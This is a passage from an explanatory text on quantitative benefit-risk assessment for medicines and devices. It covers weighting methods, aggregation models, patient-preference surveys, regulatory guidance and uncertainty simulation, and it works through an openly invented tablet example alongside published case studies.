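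Marsh and colleagues report that direct ratings of this kind tend to produce weights that are too similar across criteria. This fits a study by Fedyaeva and colleagues, summarised in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*. The study asked 25 Russian health care decision-makers about ten criteria for judging drugs for rare diseases, and the order of importance differed between direct rating and swing weighting.

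### Varying the inputs

The last step is to vary the weights and data to see whether the preferred option changes. The EMA project team proposed a chart that shows this for one weight at a time. It is green if the weight has to move by more than 15 points out of 100 to reverse the result, yellow if it has to move by 5 to 15, and red if less than 5 is enough.

The tablet's chart would be entirely green. If the other two weights stay in the same proportion to each other, placebo overtakes the tablet only when the weight for bleeding rises from 8.8 points to above 30, the weight for nausea rises from 3.5 to above 22, or the weight for strokes falls from 88 to below 68.

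The green bars could give false confidence, because they assume that the trial's results are exact. The confidence interval for the stroke effect runs from about 1 fewer stroke per 1,000 people to 39 fewer. At the low end, placebo leads by about 4.5 points, and at the high end, the tablet leads by 29. The verdict on the tablet therefore depends more on how well it prevents strokes than on the exact weights. (Simulation can vary everything at once.)

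The belimumab model compared two doses with placebo on nine criteria and, by contrast, gave a ranking that small changes in the weights could alter. The lower dose scored 42, placebo 40 and the higher dose 38, so any of the three could come first. Giving slightly more weight to allergic reactions put placebo first, and giving slightly less to possible serious harms, such as tumours, put the higher dose first.

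No such serious harms had occurred in the trials, so the assessors tried setting the weight of these harms to zero. The higher dose then scored 46, and the lower dose and placebo scored 33 each. (Angelis and Phillips also describe this lead as six points, which doesn't match their scores.) This showed the source of the disagreement, since anyone who preferred the lower dose had to be worried about harms that nobody had observed.

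However, a weight of zero means that tumours would not matter. The assessors actually argued that belimumab was unlikely to cause them, and that judgement belongs in the scores. Giving all three options the same score for serious harms would also have removed those harms from the comparison, while making the assumption of equal risk explicit. Angelis and Phillips mention that experts are often happy to put less weight on criteria with poor data. This habit favours drugs whose harms are badly studied. When regulators first approved natalizumab, they did not know it could cause a brain infection, and a model that gave unseen harms no weight would have left out this risk.

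### When the effects cannot simply be added

The additive model requires preference independence, which means that the value of a change on one criterion is the same whatever the results on the others. Marsh and colleagues give the example of a model with one criterion for how patients take a drug and another for how often they take it. An extra pill each day is a small nuisance, but an extra injection is much worse, so no single weight for frequency can be right for both. They solve this by combining the two criteria into one, with levels such as "pill twice a day" and "injection twice a week".

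Some models add points for treating a severe disease and separate points for improving health, so an ineffective drug for a severe disease would still score points for severity. Severity should instead affect how much an improvement in health is worth, because it has no value to the patient on its own.

Preference independence is about how people value effects, so it can hold even if two effects tend to occur together. In the tablet example, strokes and nausea could affect many of the same people without violating it. It would fail if having a stroke changed how much a person minded the nausea.

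Double counting is the second thing to avoid. Tervonen, Veldwijk and colleagues, in *Quantitative Benefit Risk Assessment in Medical Product Decision Making*, advise analysts to eliminate it when they choose the outcomes. Trials of drugs for psoriatic arthritis, for instance, often report how many patients improved by at least 20% on a standard scale and how many improved by at least 50%. Everyone in the second group is also in the first, so a model that includes both measures counts those patients twice and exaggerates the benefit.

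The belimumab assessors noticed this problem in their own model. One criterion was the percentage of patients whose disease score fell by at least 4 points, and another was the percentage whose score fell by more than 6. On the higher dose, 53% of patients met the first threshold, including the 37% who met the second. The assessors replaced the first criterion with the 16% who improved by 4 to 6 points, so that no patient counted toward both. They also lowered its weight to avoid the range error, because the new criterion had a smaller range.

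Marsh and colleagues warn against confusing overlap with correlation. Two criteria can be correlated and still measure separate things that matter. For example, strokes and major bleeds might both be more common in older patients, but preventing a stroke would still be a different benefit from preventing a bleed.

### Can enough minor relief outweigh a death?

Adding up also assumes that a large enough gain on any criterion can make up for a loss on any other. Suppose a death is as bad as five strokes, which the tablet's weights make equal to 250 cases of persistent nausea. A hypothetical anti-sickness drug that spared 300 people from nausea and killed one person would then have a net benefit equal to preventing 50 cases of nausea. Many people would refuse to approve the drug. Treating a death as being as bad as ten strokes would only raise the number of people who must be spared nausea to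 outweigh one death, from just over 250 to just over 500.

Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2022), in *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis*, raise this objection in general terms. The additive model can recommend a treatment that has no benefit, or one that is extremely dangerous, if it does well enough on everything else. They compare it with three alternatives, including the product model:

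Overall value = score₁^weight₁ × score₂^weight₂ × … × scoreₙ^weightₙ

Here the scores run from 0 to 1, and if any score is zero, the total is zero. Their preferred alternatives also include the Scale Loss Score, which penalises very poor results even more heavily.

Menzies and colleagues applied the models to a trial of two antidepressants, venlafaxine and fluoxetine. About 53% of patients responded to venlafaxine, 45% to fluoxetine and 37% to placebo, but the drugs caused more nausea, insomnia and anxiety. Putting the average scores from their article into the two formulas gives these totals out of 100:

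| Model and weights | Venlafaxine | Fluoxetine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal weights | 52 | 64 | 71 |
| Product, equal weights | 47 | 62 | 64 |
| Additive, more than half the weight on response | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Product, more than half the weight on response | 51 | 53 | 45 |

With equal weights, the additive model ranks placebo first by 7 points, although placebo helps the fewest patients. Few psychiatrists would accept that a lack of side effects makes up for leaving a severely depressed patient untreated. The product model cuts placebo's lead to 2 points because it penalises the low response rate more heavily.

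But much of the trouble comes from the weights. Equal weights imply that reducing nausea from 50% of patients to none is worth as much as raising the response rate from 20% to 80%. If response gets more than half the weight, both drugs score higher than placebo even in the additive model. An unwelcome result may therefore be a reason to check the weights before changing the formula.

Menzies and colleagues also compared the models in 729 simulated scenarios and found that the product model and the Scale Loss Score gave more intuitive recommendations in most of them. They judged intuitiveness partly by two principles: a treatment with almost no benefit or extreme risk should not be recommended, and people should tolerate less extra risk as the benefit grows. Saint-Hilary and colleagues had designed the Scale Loss Score to satisfy both principles, so its success is not independent evidence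 for it.

The second principle is also hard to defend for events that happen to different people. If the tablet already prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 people, preventing one more is just as valuable to the person who would have had it. The straight line therefore matches expected utility better here than the curve does.

The product model also has a practical drawback. With the tablet's original ranges and weights, it scores the tablet 49.7 and placebo 41.7. Two more bleeds per 1,000 people would put the tablet at the worst end of the bleeding range and reduce its total to zero, so it would lose to placebo however many strokes it prevented. The additive model would subtract less than one point for the same two bleeds. Anyone who uses the product model must therefore set the worst end of each range at a level that is truly unacceptable, which is a much stronger claim than calling it the worst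 level likely to occur.

A simpler remedy is to set minimum requirements and reject any option that fails them before applying the additive model to the rest. A committee might require a proven benefit and no more than one life-threatening infection per 1,000 patients. This creates a sharp cut-off. Natalizumab, with an estimated 1.5 brain infections per 1,000 patients, would be rejected, although the patients' representatives who supplied the weights in the earlier case study would have accepted eight times that rate in return for less disability.

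Curved value functions are a gentler option. If a committee thinks that a death rate of one in 1,000 is far more than twice as bad as one in 2,000, it can make the curve for deaths fall steeply between the two. The penalty still cannot exceed the criterion's full weight, so a large enough benefit on other criteria can outweigh it.

Defenders of full compensation can also reply that medicine routinely accepts such trades. If no amount of relief could justify any risk of death, doctors could not prescribe a drug for pain or nausea that killed one patient in a million. The hypothetical anti-sickness drug seems wrong mainly because its risk of death is high for the relief it offers. People who agree with this accept that enough relief can justify some risk of death, though they may disagree about how much is enough.

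### Are the weights too subjective?

No trial can show that a bleed is half as bad as a stroke. Critics can fairly say that someone who wants the tablet approved could choose weights that favour it, and that the calculation would then make a personal opinion look scientific.

The usual reply is that people still weigh the outcomes even when they don't state the weights. *Emerging Good Practices for Quantitative Benefit-Risk Assessment*, from the health economics society ISPOR, notes that frameworks without numerical weights still require a judgement about how important each outcome is. For example, a committee that accepts the trial's figures but rejects the tablet cannot think that a bleed is half as bad as a stroke and a case of nausea a fiftieth as bad.

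This reply shows that every decision sets limits on the weights, but it doesn't justify any particular figure. Rejecting the tablet commits a committee only to a broad range of weights, whereas the additive model requires exact ones. That is why the last step, varying the inputs, matters so much. If all the weights the committee considers reasonable lead to the same choice, its members don't have to agree on exact weights.

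Angelis and Phillips also cite Paul Meehl's psychological research from the 1950s, which found that simple additive formulas predicted patients' behaviour better than clinicians did. By 1996, researchers had collected 136 such comparisons, and only about 5% favoured the clinicians. Angelis and Phillips attribute this to people's limited ability to combine many pieces of information in their heads.

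Those studies tested predictions, which investigators could check against later outcomes, but no such check exists for whether a committee was right to accept eight bleeds in return for 20 fewer strokes. The evidence supports having a computer do the addition once people have chosen the scores and weights, but it does not show that the weights are right.

IMI PROTECT accepts that unstated weights are good enough in simple cases, where there are few effects and options and it is obvious which effects matter more. It considers the mental effort too great when there are several drugs with different advantages. Even someone confident in the answer would struggle to explain it to others.

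### How exact is the total?

The decimal places in the totals of 54.4 and 42.1 reflect only the arithmetic, not precise measurement. The size of the gap also depends on how the analyst sets up the model. With local ranges, the tablet scores 100 for strokes and 0 for both harms, and placebo scores the reverse. The swing weights become 20 for strokes, 4 for bleeds and 2 for nausea, giving totals of 76.9 for the tablet and 23.1 for placebo. The tablet's lead is then 53.8 points, although the data and the relative weights are the same and the gain is still 14 stroke-equivalents.

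Ratios between total scores are no more reliable. Dividing 54.4 by 42.1 makes the tablet appear 1.3 times as good as placebo, but with the local ranges it appears 3.3 times as good. IMI PROTECT warns against such ratios because zero on these scales is only the bottom of a chosen range, like zero degrees Celsius.

IMI PROTECT also discusses the complaint that a single number gives a false impression of simplicity and hides expert judgement. It replies that the total was never meant to be a universal truth, and that readers should interpret it in light of the weights behind it. It concedes that people unfamiliar with the method may still misread the total, and suggests that analysts who expect this explain it further or present only the qualitative comparison.

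Converting the result back into events makes it harder to misread. For the tablet, a report could state that the net gain equals preventing 14 strokes per 1,000 people if a bleed counts as half a stroke and nausea as a fiftieth. It could add that uncertainty about strokes alone puts the figure between a net loss of 5 and a net gain of 33.

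## Whose preferences set the weights

The tablet in the example is invented, and so are its weights, which count a major bleed as half a stroke and persistent nausea as a fiftieth of a stroke. For a real drug, somebody has to choose the weights, and people choose different ones. Researchers collect these preferences in several ways, from workshops with a handful of experts to online surveys of hundreds of patients.

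Researchers usually infer the weights from people's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, which are called stated preferences. Patients' actual choices are harder to use, because patients can't choose a drug that is not yet on sale, and real decisions mix the patient's wishes with the doctor's advice. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation in patients with multiple sclerosis?* concludes that decisions about natalizumab depend less on a patient's calculated risk of PML, a brain infection, than researchers had expected. The subjective views and experiences of patients and their neurologists mattered more.

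### Workshops, thresholds and lists

Swing weighting, the method used in the previous section, often takes place in a workshop. Participants typically write down their own weight for each swing from worst to best, explain why their weights differ, and then either agree on one weight or keep a range. Dividing each swing weight by the number of events it covers gives the weight of a single stroke or bleed.

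A workshop lets participants ask questions and give reasons, but it involves few people, and one confident speaker can sway the rest. The two patient representatives who supplied the weights for natalizumab could not show how much patients differ. Researchers can also run the exercise as an online survey, as Whichello, Smith and colleagues did in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (2023) with 459 Dutch adults with diabetes.

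The threshold technique finds the point at which a person changes their mind. An interviewer might offer a woman a tablet that lowers her risk of stroke from 6% to 4% and raises her risk of a major bleed by 1 percentage point. If she accepts, the interviewer raises the extra bleeding risk to 5 points, and if she then refuses, lowers it to 3. If further questions show that her limit is 4 points, she regards 4 points of bleeding risk as equal to 2 points of stroke risk, which again makes a bleed half as bad as a stroke.

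This method gives a separate limit for each respondent, so researchers can report how many people would accept a given risk. But it tests only one trade at a time, and the starting figure may influence the answer. Someone who first hears "5 points" may settle on a higher limit than someone who first hears "1 point".

In best-worst scaling, respondents see a short list of items and pick the two extremes. A man might see "a major bleed", "nausea on most days" and "a blood test every month", and choose which would bother him most and which least. He then does the same with other combinations. The simplest score for an item is the number of times people chose it as most bothersome, minus the number of times they chose it as least bothersome, divided by the number of times it appeared. If 200 people each see the bleed in four lists, and together choose it as most bothersome 500 times and least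 bothersome 100 times, its score is (500 − 100) ÷ 800 = 0.5.

These scores rank the items, but a score of 0.5 is not twice as bad as one of 0.25. A score of zero means only that people chose the item as the worst and as the least bad equally often. The list also omits how likely each harm is, so the scores can't serve directly as weights for a drug. Researchers can include the probabilities by describing a complete treatment and asking people to choose its best and worst features, but they then need a statistical model to turn the choices into weights.

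### A choice experiment for the tablet

A discrete-choice experiment is a series of choices between hypothetical treatments. One question about the tablet might look like this:

| Chance over two years | Medicine A | Medicine B |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 4% | 6% |
| Major bleed | 3% | 1% |
| Persistent nausea | 15% | 5% |

The respondent picks A or B, and then answers perhaps ten more questions with different percentages. Nobody has to state a weight. The researchers estimate the weights from the pattern of choices, using a model in which each medicine has a utility and people are more likely to choose the one with the higher utility. Suppose that the estimates, called coefficients, are:

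- Stroke: utility falls by 0.40 per percentage point of risk.
- Major bleed: utility falls by 0.20 per percentage point.
- Persistent nausea: utility falls by 0.008 per percentage point.

Medicine A has 2 points less stroke risk, 2 points more bleeding risk and 10 points more nausea than B:

Utility of A − utility of B = (2 × 0.40) − (2 × 0.20) − (10 × 0.008) = 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32

In the usual model, the share of people who choose A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.32), or 58%. A computer finds the coefficients that best fit all the respondents' choices.

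All the coefficients shrink if respondents answer carelessly, so the size of any one means little, and the weights are calculated from their ratios. Dividing each coefficient by the one for stroke gives 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5 for a bleed and 0.008 ÷ 0.40 = 0.02 for nausea, which are the weights used for the tablet so far.

The coefficients also give the maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of a stated harm that a person would accept for a stated benefit:

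Maximum acceptable risk = utility gained from the benefit ÷ utility lost per percentage point of risk

The tablet lowers the risk of stroke by 2 points, which is worth 0.80. If bleeding were its only harm, the maximum acceptable increase in bleeding would be 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 percentage points. Subtracting 0.08 for nausea lowers the limit to 0.72 ÷ 0.20 = 3.6 points. The tablet increases bleeding by 0.8 points, well within the limit.

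A maximum acceptable risk of 3.6 points is the added risk at which the model predicts that about half of respondents would refuse the tablet. The formula also assumes that each extra point of risk is as bad as the one before. If the survey never showed a bleeding risk above 3%, no respondent said how they would react to 4.6%, the placebo group's 1% plus the acceptable 3.6 points.

Researchers can combine the coefficients with trial results. In *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018) applied patients' weights to clinical trial data on epilepsy drugs to estimate each drug's expected utility.

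### How much risk of PML would patients accept?

In a choice experiment on multiple sclerosis, 651 patients chose between pairs of hypothetical treatments that differed in their benefits and risks of serious harm. The time before disability got worse influenced their choices more than any other feature. The researchers calculated how much risk patients would accept for a treatment that cut relapses from four to one and delayed progression by five years instead of three. On average, they would accept a yearly risk of up to 0.38% of death or disability from PML, 0.39% of death from liver failure, or 0.48% of death from leukaemia.

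Natalizumab's estimated risk in the earlier case study was 1.5 cases of PML per 1,000 patients over two years, or about 0.075% a year. The patients' limit is five times as high. The real margin may be wider, because the limit refers to death or disability and some patients recover from PML. According to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* (Tur, Tintoré and colleagues, 2013), PML may kill about 20% of those who get it and seriously disable 40% of the survivors, or 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52% of cases in total. If only those cases count, natalizumab's yearly risk is about 0.039%, roughly a tenth of what the average respondent would accept.

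An average isn't enough to decide the matter for a patient at unusually high risk. Tur and colleagues cite an estimate of 11.1 cases per 1,000 among patients with all three of the risk factors described earlier, over seven times the figure in the case study. The respondents may also have been atypical. The researchers recruited them from a website and from clinical trials, and focused on people who had received drugs by infusion. Such people may already have accepted more risk than most.

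*Patient preferences for attributes of multiple sclerosis disease-modifying therapies* (2015) describes a related method, in which patients rated treatments instead of choosing between them. Each extra percentage point of risk of death or severe disability lowered a treatment's rating by 1.15 points, so a benefit that raised the rating by 2.3 points would offset an extra risk of 2 percentage points. As in the choice experiment, patients cared about symptoms and about preventing progression, but they gave little importance to preventing relapses, the benefit that trials had established. They also strongly preferred a daily pill to every other way of taking a drug. If these preferences are typical, a benefit-risk analysis that counts mostly relapses is based on an outcome that matters little to many patients.

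### Weight-loss devices and an FDA approval

*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports a discrete-choice experiment sponsored by the FDA's device centre. The respondents were 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. They compared hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features.

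Ho and colleagues used the answers to build a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss for which a patient would accept a device's risks, and the highest risk of death a patient would tolerate for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would require a loss of about 10% of body weight, lasting five years, to accept a device with a 0.01% risk of death. Ho and colleagues considered risk-tolerant patients because they wanted regulators to be able to approve an effective device for those who would choose it, even if the average patient would not.

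In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that uses electrical pulses to block signals in the vagus nerve, which connects the brain and stomach. The agency considered the survey before it decided, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses patient preference data to approve obesity device* (2015). In *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, RTI, a research organisation whose staff helped run the survey, calls this the first FDA approval to take account of patient preference evidence.

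Maestro, a weight-loss device, was a borderline case. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA's summary of the evidence, describes a trial that assigned 162 patients to a working device and 77 to an inactive one. After a year, patients in the active group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight (the weight above a BMI of 25), compared with 15.9% in the other group. The difference of 8.5 points was statistically significant but below the trial's goal of at least 10. The device also narrowly missed its second goal, which was for at least 45% of patients to lose a quarter of their excess weight; 38.3% did.

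Converting these figures to percentages of total body weight allows a rough comparison with the survey. The average patient had a BMI of 40.9, so about 39% of body weight was excess. Losing 24.4% of that excess means losing about 9.5% of body weight, close to the 10% in the example from Ho and colleagues. But patients with the inactive device lost about 6%, so the working device accounts for only about 3 percentage points. Whether the survey supports approval depends heavily on which figure a regulator uses, the total loss or the difference between the groups.

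The comparison has other gaps. The respondents considered a loss that lasted five years, while the trial had results for 18 months. Nobody in the trial died, but a trial of this size would have a 98% chance of recording no deaths even if the risk of death were 0.01%. About 8.6% of patients in the active group had a serious adverse event related to the device or the surgery, and the survey's weights for such events matter as much as its figure for mortality. The survey probably helped the FDA judge whether a modest benefit was worth having, but it didn't add to the evidence on harm.

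### Do patients accept more risk than doctors?

People with multiple sclerosis who take natalizumab appear willing to accept higher risks of PML than their physicians are, according to a study cited by Tur and colleagues. Professionals who care for people with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, may also value outcomes differently from their patients, according to *Leveraging patient experience data to guide medicines development, regulation, access decisions and clinical care in the EU*.

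But doctors sometimes complain of the opposite. Cleveland Clinic's *A window into patients perceptions of the risks of multiple sclerosis therapies* reports that patients differ widely in how much risk they are comfortable with. It quotes two neurologists, McDonnell and Marriott, who worried that many patients seemed unwilling to take any risk for a benefit many people would consider reasonable.

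Both observations could be correct if they concern different patients. Tur and colleagues asked 114 people on natalizumab and 22 on milder first-line drugs how willing they would be to stay on a drug with a given yearly risk of a serious side effect. The answers ran from 0 (not at all) to 10 (without any doubt):

| Yearly risk | Average score, natalizumab | Average score, first-line drugs |
|---|---|---|
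| 1 in 2,000,000 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 600,000 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 50 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The natalizumab patients accepted more risk at every level. Tur and colleagues could not tell whether patients more willing to take risks had chosen natalizumab or whether needing a stronger drug had made patients more willing. Scores also varied widely within the natalizumab group, with an average of 3.0 points and a standard deviation of 3.4 at a risk of 1 in 50. Neither disability level nor the number of earlier relapses predicted a patient's score, though patients with higher neuroticism scores accepted somewhat more risk. A committee that wants patients' views therefore has to decide which patients to ask.

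Some of the disagreement with doctors may be about facts. *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge* describes a study in which 51.5% of patients underestimated the risk of PML after two years of natalizumab. A patient who continues treatment because they underestimate this risk may give PML the same weight as their neurologist does. Choice experiments reduce this problem by stating the risk in the question, if respondents take the figure seriously.

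Regulators are harder to compare with either group because they seldom publish numerical weights. Even a regulator who shares a patient's weights can reach a different decision, because the regulator decides for everyone who might take the drug. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance that it may reject a drug that some patients would choose.

### How much do the answers depend on the question?

Whichello and colleagues note that evidence directly comparing elicitation methods is limited. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research, treatment guidelines and regulatory processes*, which resulted from an expert meeting organised by the World Health Organization and others, lists discrete-choice experiments and best-worst scaling among the most common methods, but describes the usefulness of stated-preference studies as "still not well established". The Russian decision-makers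 mentioned earlier ranked criteria differently with direct ratings than with swing weighting, so the choice of method can change the ranking even for the same people.

People's responses to very small risks are a particular problem. In the table above, moving from 1 in 2,000,000 to 1 in 600,000 lowered the first-line patients' average score by 1.2 points, and moving from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100 lowered it by 2.3 points. The second increase in risk was about 8,400 times as large as the first, but the drop in score was only about twice as large. Among natalizumab patients, the second drop was about nine times as large as the first. Ratings are not utilities, and 22 people is a small group, but patients probably reacted partly to the order of the scenarios, from safest to most dangerous, and not only to the probabilities. The Danes who accepted a heart drug equally often whatever its NNT were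 even less sensitive to the numbers.

This can badly distort a maximum acceptable risk. Suppose one version of the tablet survey shows bleeding risks of 1% and 3%, and another shows 1% and 11%. If respondents treat each pair as "low" and "high", the move from low to high lowers utility by 0.40 in both versions. The coefficient is 0.20 per percentage point in the first and 0.04 in the second. With nausea left out, the maximum acceptable increase in bleeding is 4 percentage points in the first version and 20 in the second. Real respondents probably attend to the numbers more closely than this, but researchers can check whether the range affects the results by giving different ranges to different people.

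Wording may matter too. In the multiple sclerosis experiment, patients would accept about a quarter more risk of dying from leukaemia than from liver failure. Perhaps they expected leukaemia to kill more slowly or thought it treatable, or the difference may be due to chance. If it reflects only the names of the diseases, the weight given to a death would depend on how the researchers described it.

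The surveys still have some value. At a 6% risk of stroke, the tablet is worth taking as long as a bleed is less than 2.25 times as bad as a stroke, so the weight of 0.5 could be off by a factor of four without changing the decision. For a patient near the break-even risk of 1.8%, a much smaller error would change it.

### Patients, experts or the public?

The case for using patients' weights is that patients live with the results. A doctor may know more about how often nausea occurs, but has no special authority to judge how much of it is worth tolerating. ICH, the international body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, warns in its draft guideline *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* that healthcare professionals' preferences may differ from patients' and should not replace them.

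Who counts as a patient is less obvious when the drug prevents disease. Most people who might take the tablet have never had a stroke. ICH accepts that healthy people and those at risk can contribute useful views on preventive treatment, but these people have to imagine having a stroke. Survivors know what it is like, yet many people adapt to a disability and rate it as less bad than they had expected. Asking survivors could therefore lower the weight given to strokes and weaken the case for preventing them.

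Experts have seen many patients with each outcome, including rare ones such as PML that few survey respondents will have encountered. They are also more used to working with small probabilities. These are good reasons to let experts estimate the risks and describe the outcomes, but weaker reasons to let them decide how a year of nausea compares with a small chance of a stroke, which is a question about values.

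The usual argument for using the public's weights is that where taxpayers fund treatment, they have a claim to decide what counts as a benefit. A single set of public values also lets a health service compare treatments for different diseases, and England's health technology agency, NICE, uses the general public's valuations of states of health for this purpose. The public also has a stake when a drug can harm people who don't take it, as opioids can when someone else in the household misuses them. These reasons don't apply to approving the tablet, because its harms affect only the people who choose to take it.

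Even when the weights come from patients, averaging them can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the people eligible for the tablet weight nausea at 0.02 and half at 0.30. Per 1,000 people treated, the tablet does as much good as preventing 14 strokes in the first group and as much harm as causing 14 in the second (20 − 4 − 30), so its average net benefit is zero. But if doctors explain the effects and patients choose for themselves, only those who benefit by their own standards will take it. This is the reasoning behind approving a device for risk-tolerant patients. Leaving the choice to patients works less well if they misunderstand the risks or if stopping treatment can't undo the harm.

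### The FDA's current guidance

The FDA's current guidance on patient preferences for medical devices, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, dates from March 2026 and replaces a 2016 version. The guidance isn't binding on companies or the agency, and companies don't have to submit preference studies. The 2016 version mainly concerned the decision to approve a device after its trials were over, whereas the new one covers every stage from early design to monitoring after sale.

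Gebben, a health economist at the device centre, explains the changes in a talk of the same title. The definition of patient preference information is unchanged. It includes interviews and numerical surveys that assess how desirable or acceptable patients find the alternatives. Companies had asked which methods to use, so the FDA added an appendix of possible analyses, which Gebben describes as a starting point and not a "cookbook". He suggests, for example, that a company planning a trial could use best-worst scaling to find out which outcomes matter most to patients. A new section covers how to design a study to suit a particular regulatory question.

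Lack of clarity on these points had limited the use of patient preference evidence. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, written while the 2016 guidance was in force, counted only five completed device marketing decisions that had included such evidence. It attributed this partly to uncertainty about study design and a lack of standards for choosing a method.

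The FDA's drug centre started with a more qualitative approach, which *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments* contrasts with the device centre's choice experiment on obesity. The ICH draft, released in November 2025, would give drug companies common principles for both kinds of study. It recommends that they justify using a survey from one region to support a decision in another, plan the analysis in advance, and test the questions before the main study. It also allows for using preference studies to weight the parts of a combined trial outcome, such as one that counts deaths, strokes and hospital admissions together.

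The draft E22 guideline does not cover caregivers' preferences, except to note that they may be informative but can't replace those of patients. According to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical industry urges ICH to expand E22 guideline to cover caregiver input*, drug companies and industry groups have asked for them to be covered because some patients are too young or too incapacitated to answer questions about their preferences themselves.

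## Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

The invented tablet's net gain of 14 stroke-equivalents per 1,000 people depends on uncertain event rates and weights. A trial four times as large would halve the margin of error on each difference in event rates, but it would not reduce the uncertainty in the weights. A larger preference survey would estimate the average weight more precisely, but patients would still disagree about the weights.

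### Simulating the effects

The earlier calculations varied one input at a time. A simulation varies all the event rates together:

1. Describe the plausible values of each event rate with a probability distribution.
2. Draw one value at random for each rate in each group.
3. Calculate the net gain from those values, using the chosen weights.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the drug comes out ahead.

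Analysts often use the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), to describe uncertainty about the rate of an event that either happens or doesn't. If every rate was equally plausible before the trial, a is the number of people who had the event plus 1, and b is the number who did not plus 1. The tablet group had 40 strokes among 1,000 people, which gives Beta(41, 961). Most values drawn from this distribution lie between about 3% and 5.4%.

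With a bleed counted as half a stroke and nausea as a fiftieth, three draws might look like this:

| Draw | Strokes prevented per 1,000 | Extra bleeds | Extra cases of nausea | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5 | 111 | 13 − 2.5 − 2.2 = 8.3 |
| 2 | 31 | 10 | 92 | 31 − 5.0 − 1.8 = 24.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 104 | 4 − 4.5 − 2.1 = −2.6 |

Over many draws, the tablet beats placebo about 92% of the time, and 95% of the results lie between a net loss of 6 and a net gain of 34. Nearly all of this spread comes from uncertainty about strokes, since nausea has so little weight that even a large error in counting it hardly changes the total. If a trial with 4,000 people in each group found the same rates, the probability that the tablet beats placebo would rise to more than 99%.

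This simulation draws each rate separately, which assumes that an error in one is unrelated to an error in another. That may be wrong if the same people tend to have both events. *Bayesian Benefit-Risk Assessment with Dependent Outcomes via Latent Factor Models* (2022) presents a model that allows for linked outcomes and carries the uncertainty through to the total score. The assumption matters little for the tablet, because the probability would stay between about 87% and 98% even if the errors were as closely linked as possible.

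The probability that a drug has the better balance of benefit and risk also depends on how heavily each is weighted. In *An IMI PROTECT case study*, Hallgreen, Quartey and colleagues used a simulation to compare the antibiotic telithromycin with standard antibiotics for bacterial sinusitis. About 81% of patients recovered on telithromycin and 77% on the other drugs, while 2.8% and 1.9%, respectively, had a side effect of special concern, such as liver or heart trouble. If one side effect counts as much as one cure, the probability that telithromycin has the better balance is 0.76. If it counts as much as four cures, the probability is 0.50.

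### Harms that did not appear in the trial

A trial in which nobody had a particular harm does not show that the harm never happens. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n people have the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no cases is very close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

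95% upper limit = 3 ÷ number of people observed without a case

A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a harm that affects up to about one person in 1,000. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of the fatal liver failure imagined earlier, which affects one person in 5,000, investigators would need to give the tablet to about 15,000 people. The rule also applies outside drug trials, including to tests for rare catastrophic failures in AI systems.

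None of the 750 patients who took telithromycin in the main sinusitis trials had a heart-related side effect, which puts the upper limit on the rate at one in 250. A later study of 565 patients recorded one case. A single case may be due to chance, but a rate of one in 565 is well below that limit.

The invented trial gave the tablet to 1,000 people, so even if none of them died of liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. If a death counts as five strokes, as in an earlier example, that is 15 stroke-equivalents, more than the net gain of 14. A simulation can include this possibility by adding a row for fatal liver failure with no cases in either group. The probability that the tablet does more good than harm then falls by about four percentage points.

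The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guidance document for drug companies, states that trials before approval cannot detect every harm. For long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, it generally recommends that 1,500 people take the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at 0.2%, or one in 500. For a harm that takes a year to develop, only the 100 people treated for a year count, and the limit is 3%.

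The guidance suggests a larger group may be appropriate when only a fraction of patients will benefit, as with some preventive drugs for healthy people. The tablet fits this description. More generally, the FDA tolerates less uncertainty about risk when a drug has fewer benefits.

The rule of three is most useful for events that hardly ever happen without the drug. A single case of a liver disease that is almost unknown otherwise would be noticed, but one extra heart attack per 1,000 people would be hard to distinguish from the heart attacks that happen anyway. Investigators would need a comparison group and far more patients than the rule suggests to detect that increase.

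### Trying all the plausible weights

Exact weights can make a close decision look more settled than it is. E, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making*, applied eight methods to rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that Europe withdrew in 2009 because of psychiatric side effects. With weights based on the ratings of doctors and regulators, small changes were enough to reverse the preferred option. With weights based on the ratings of laypeople, rimonabant was the preferred option and the result was fairly stable. The raters were all members of the project team, with statisticians standing in for the laypeople, so the difference is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

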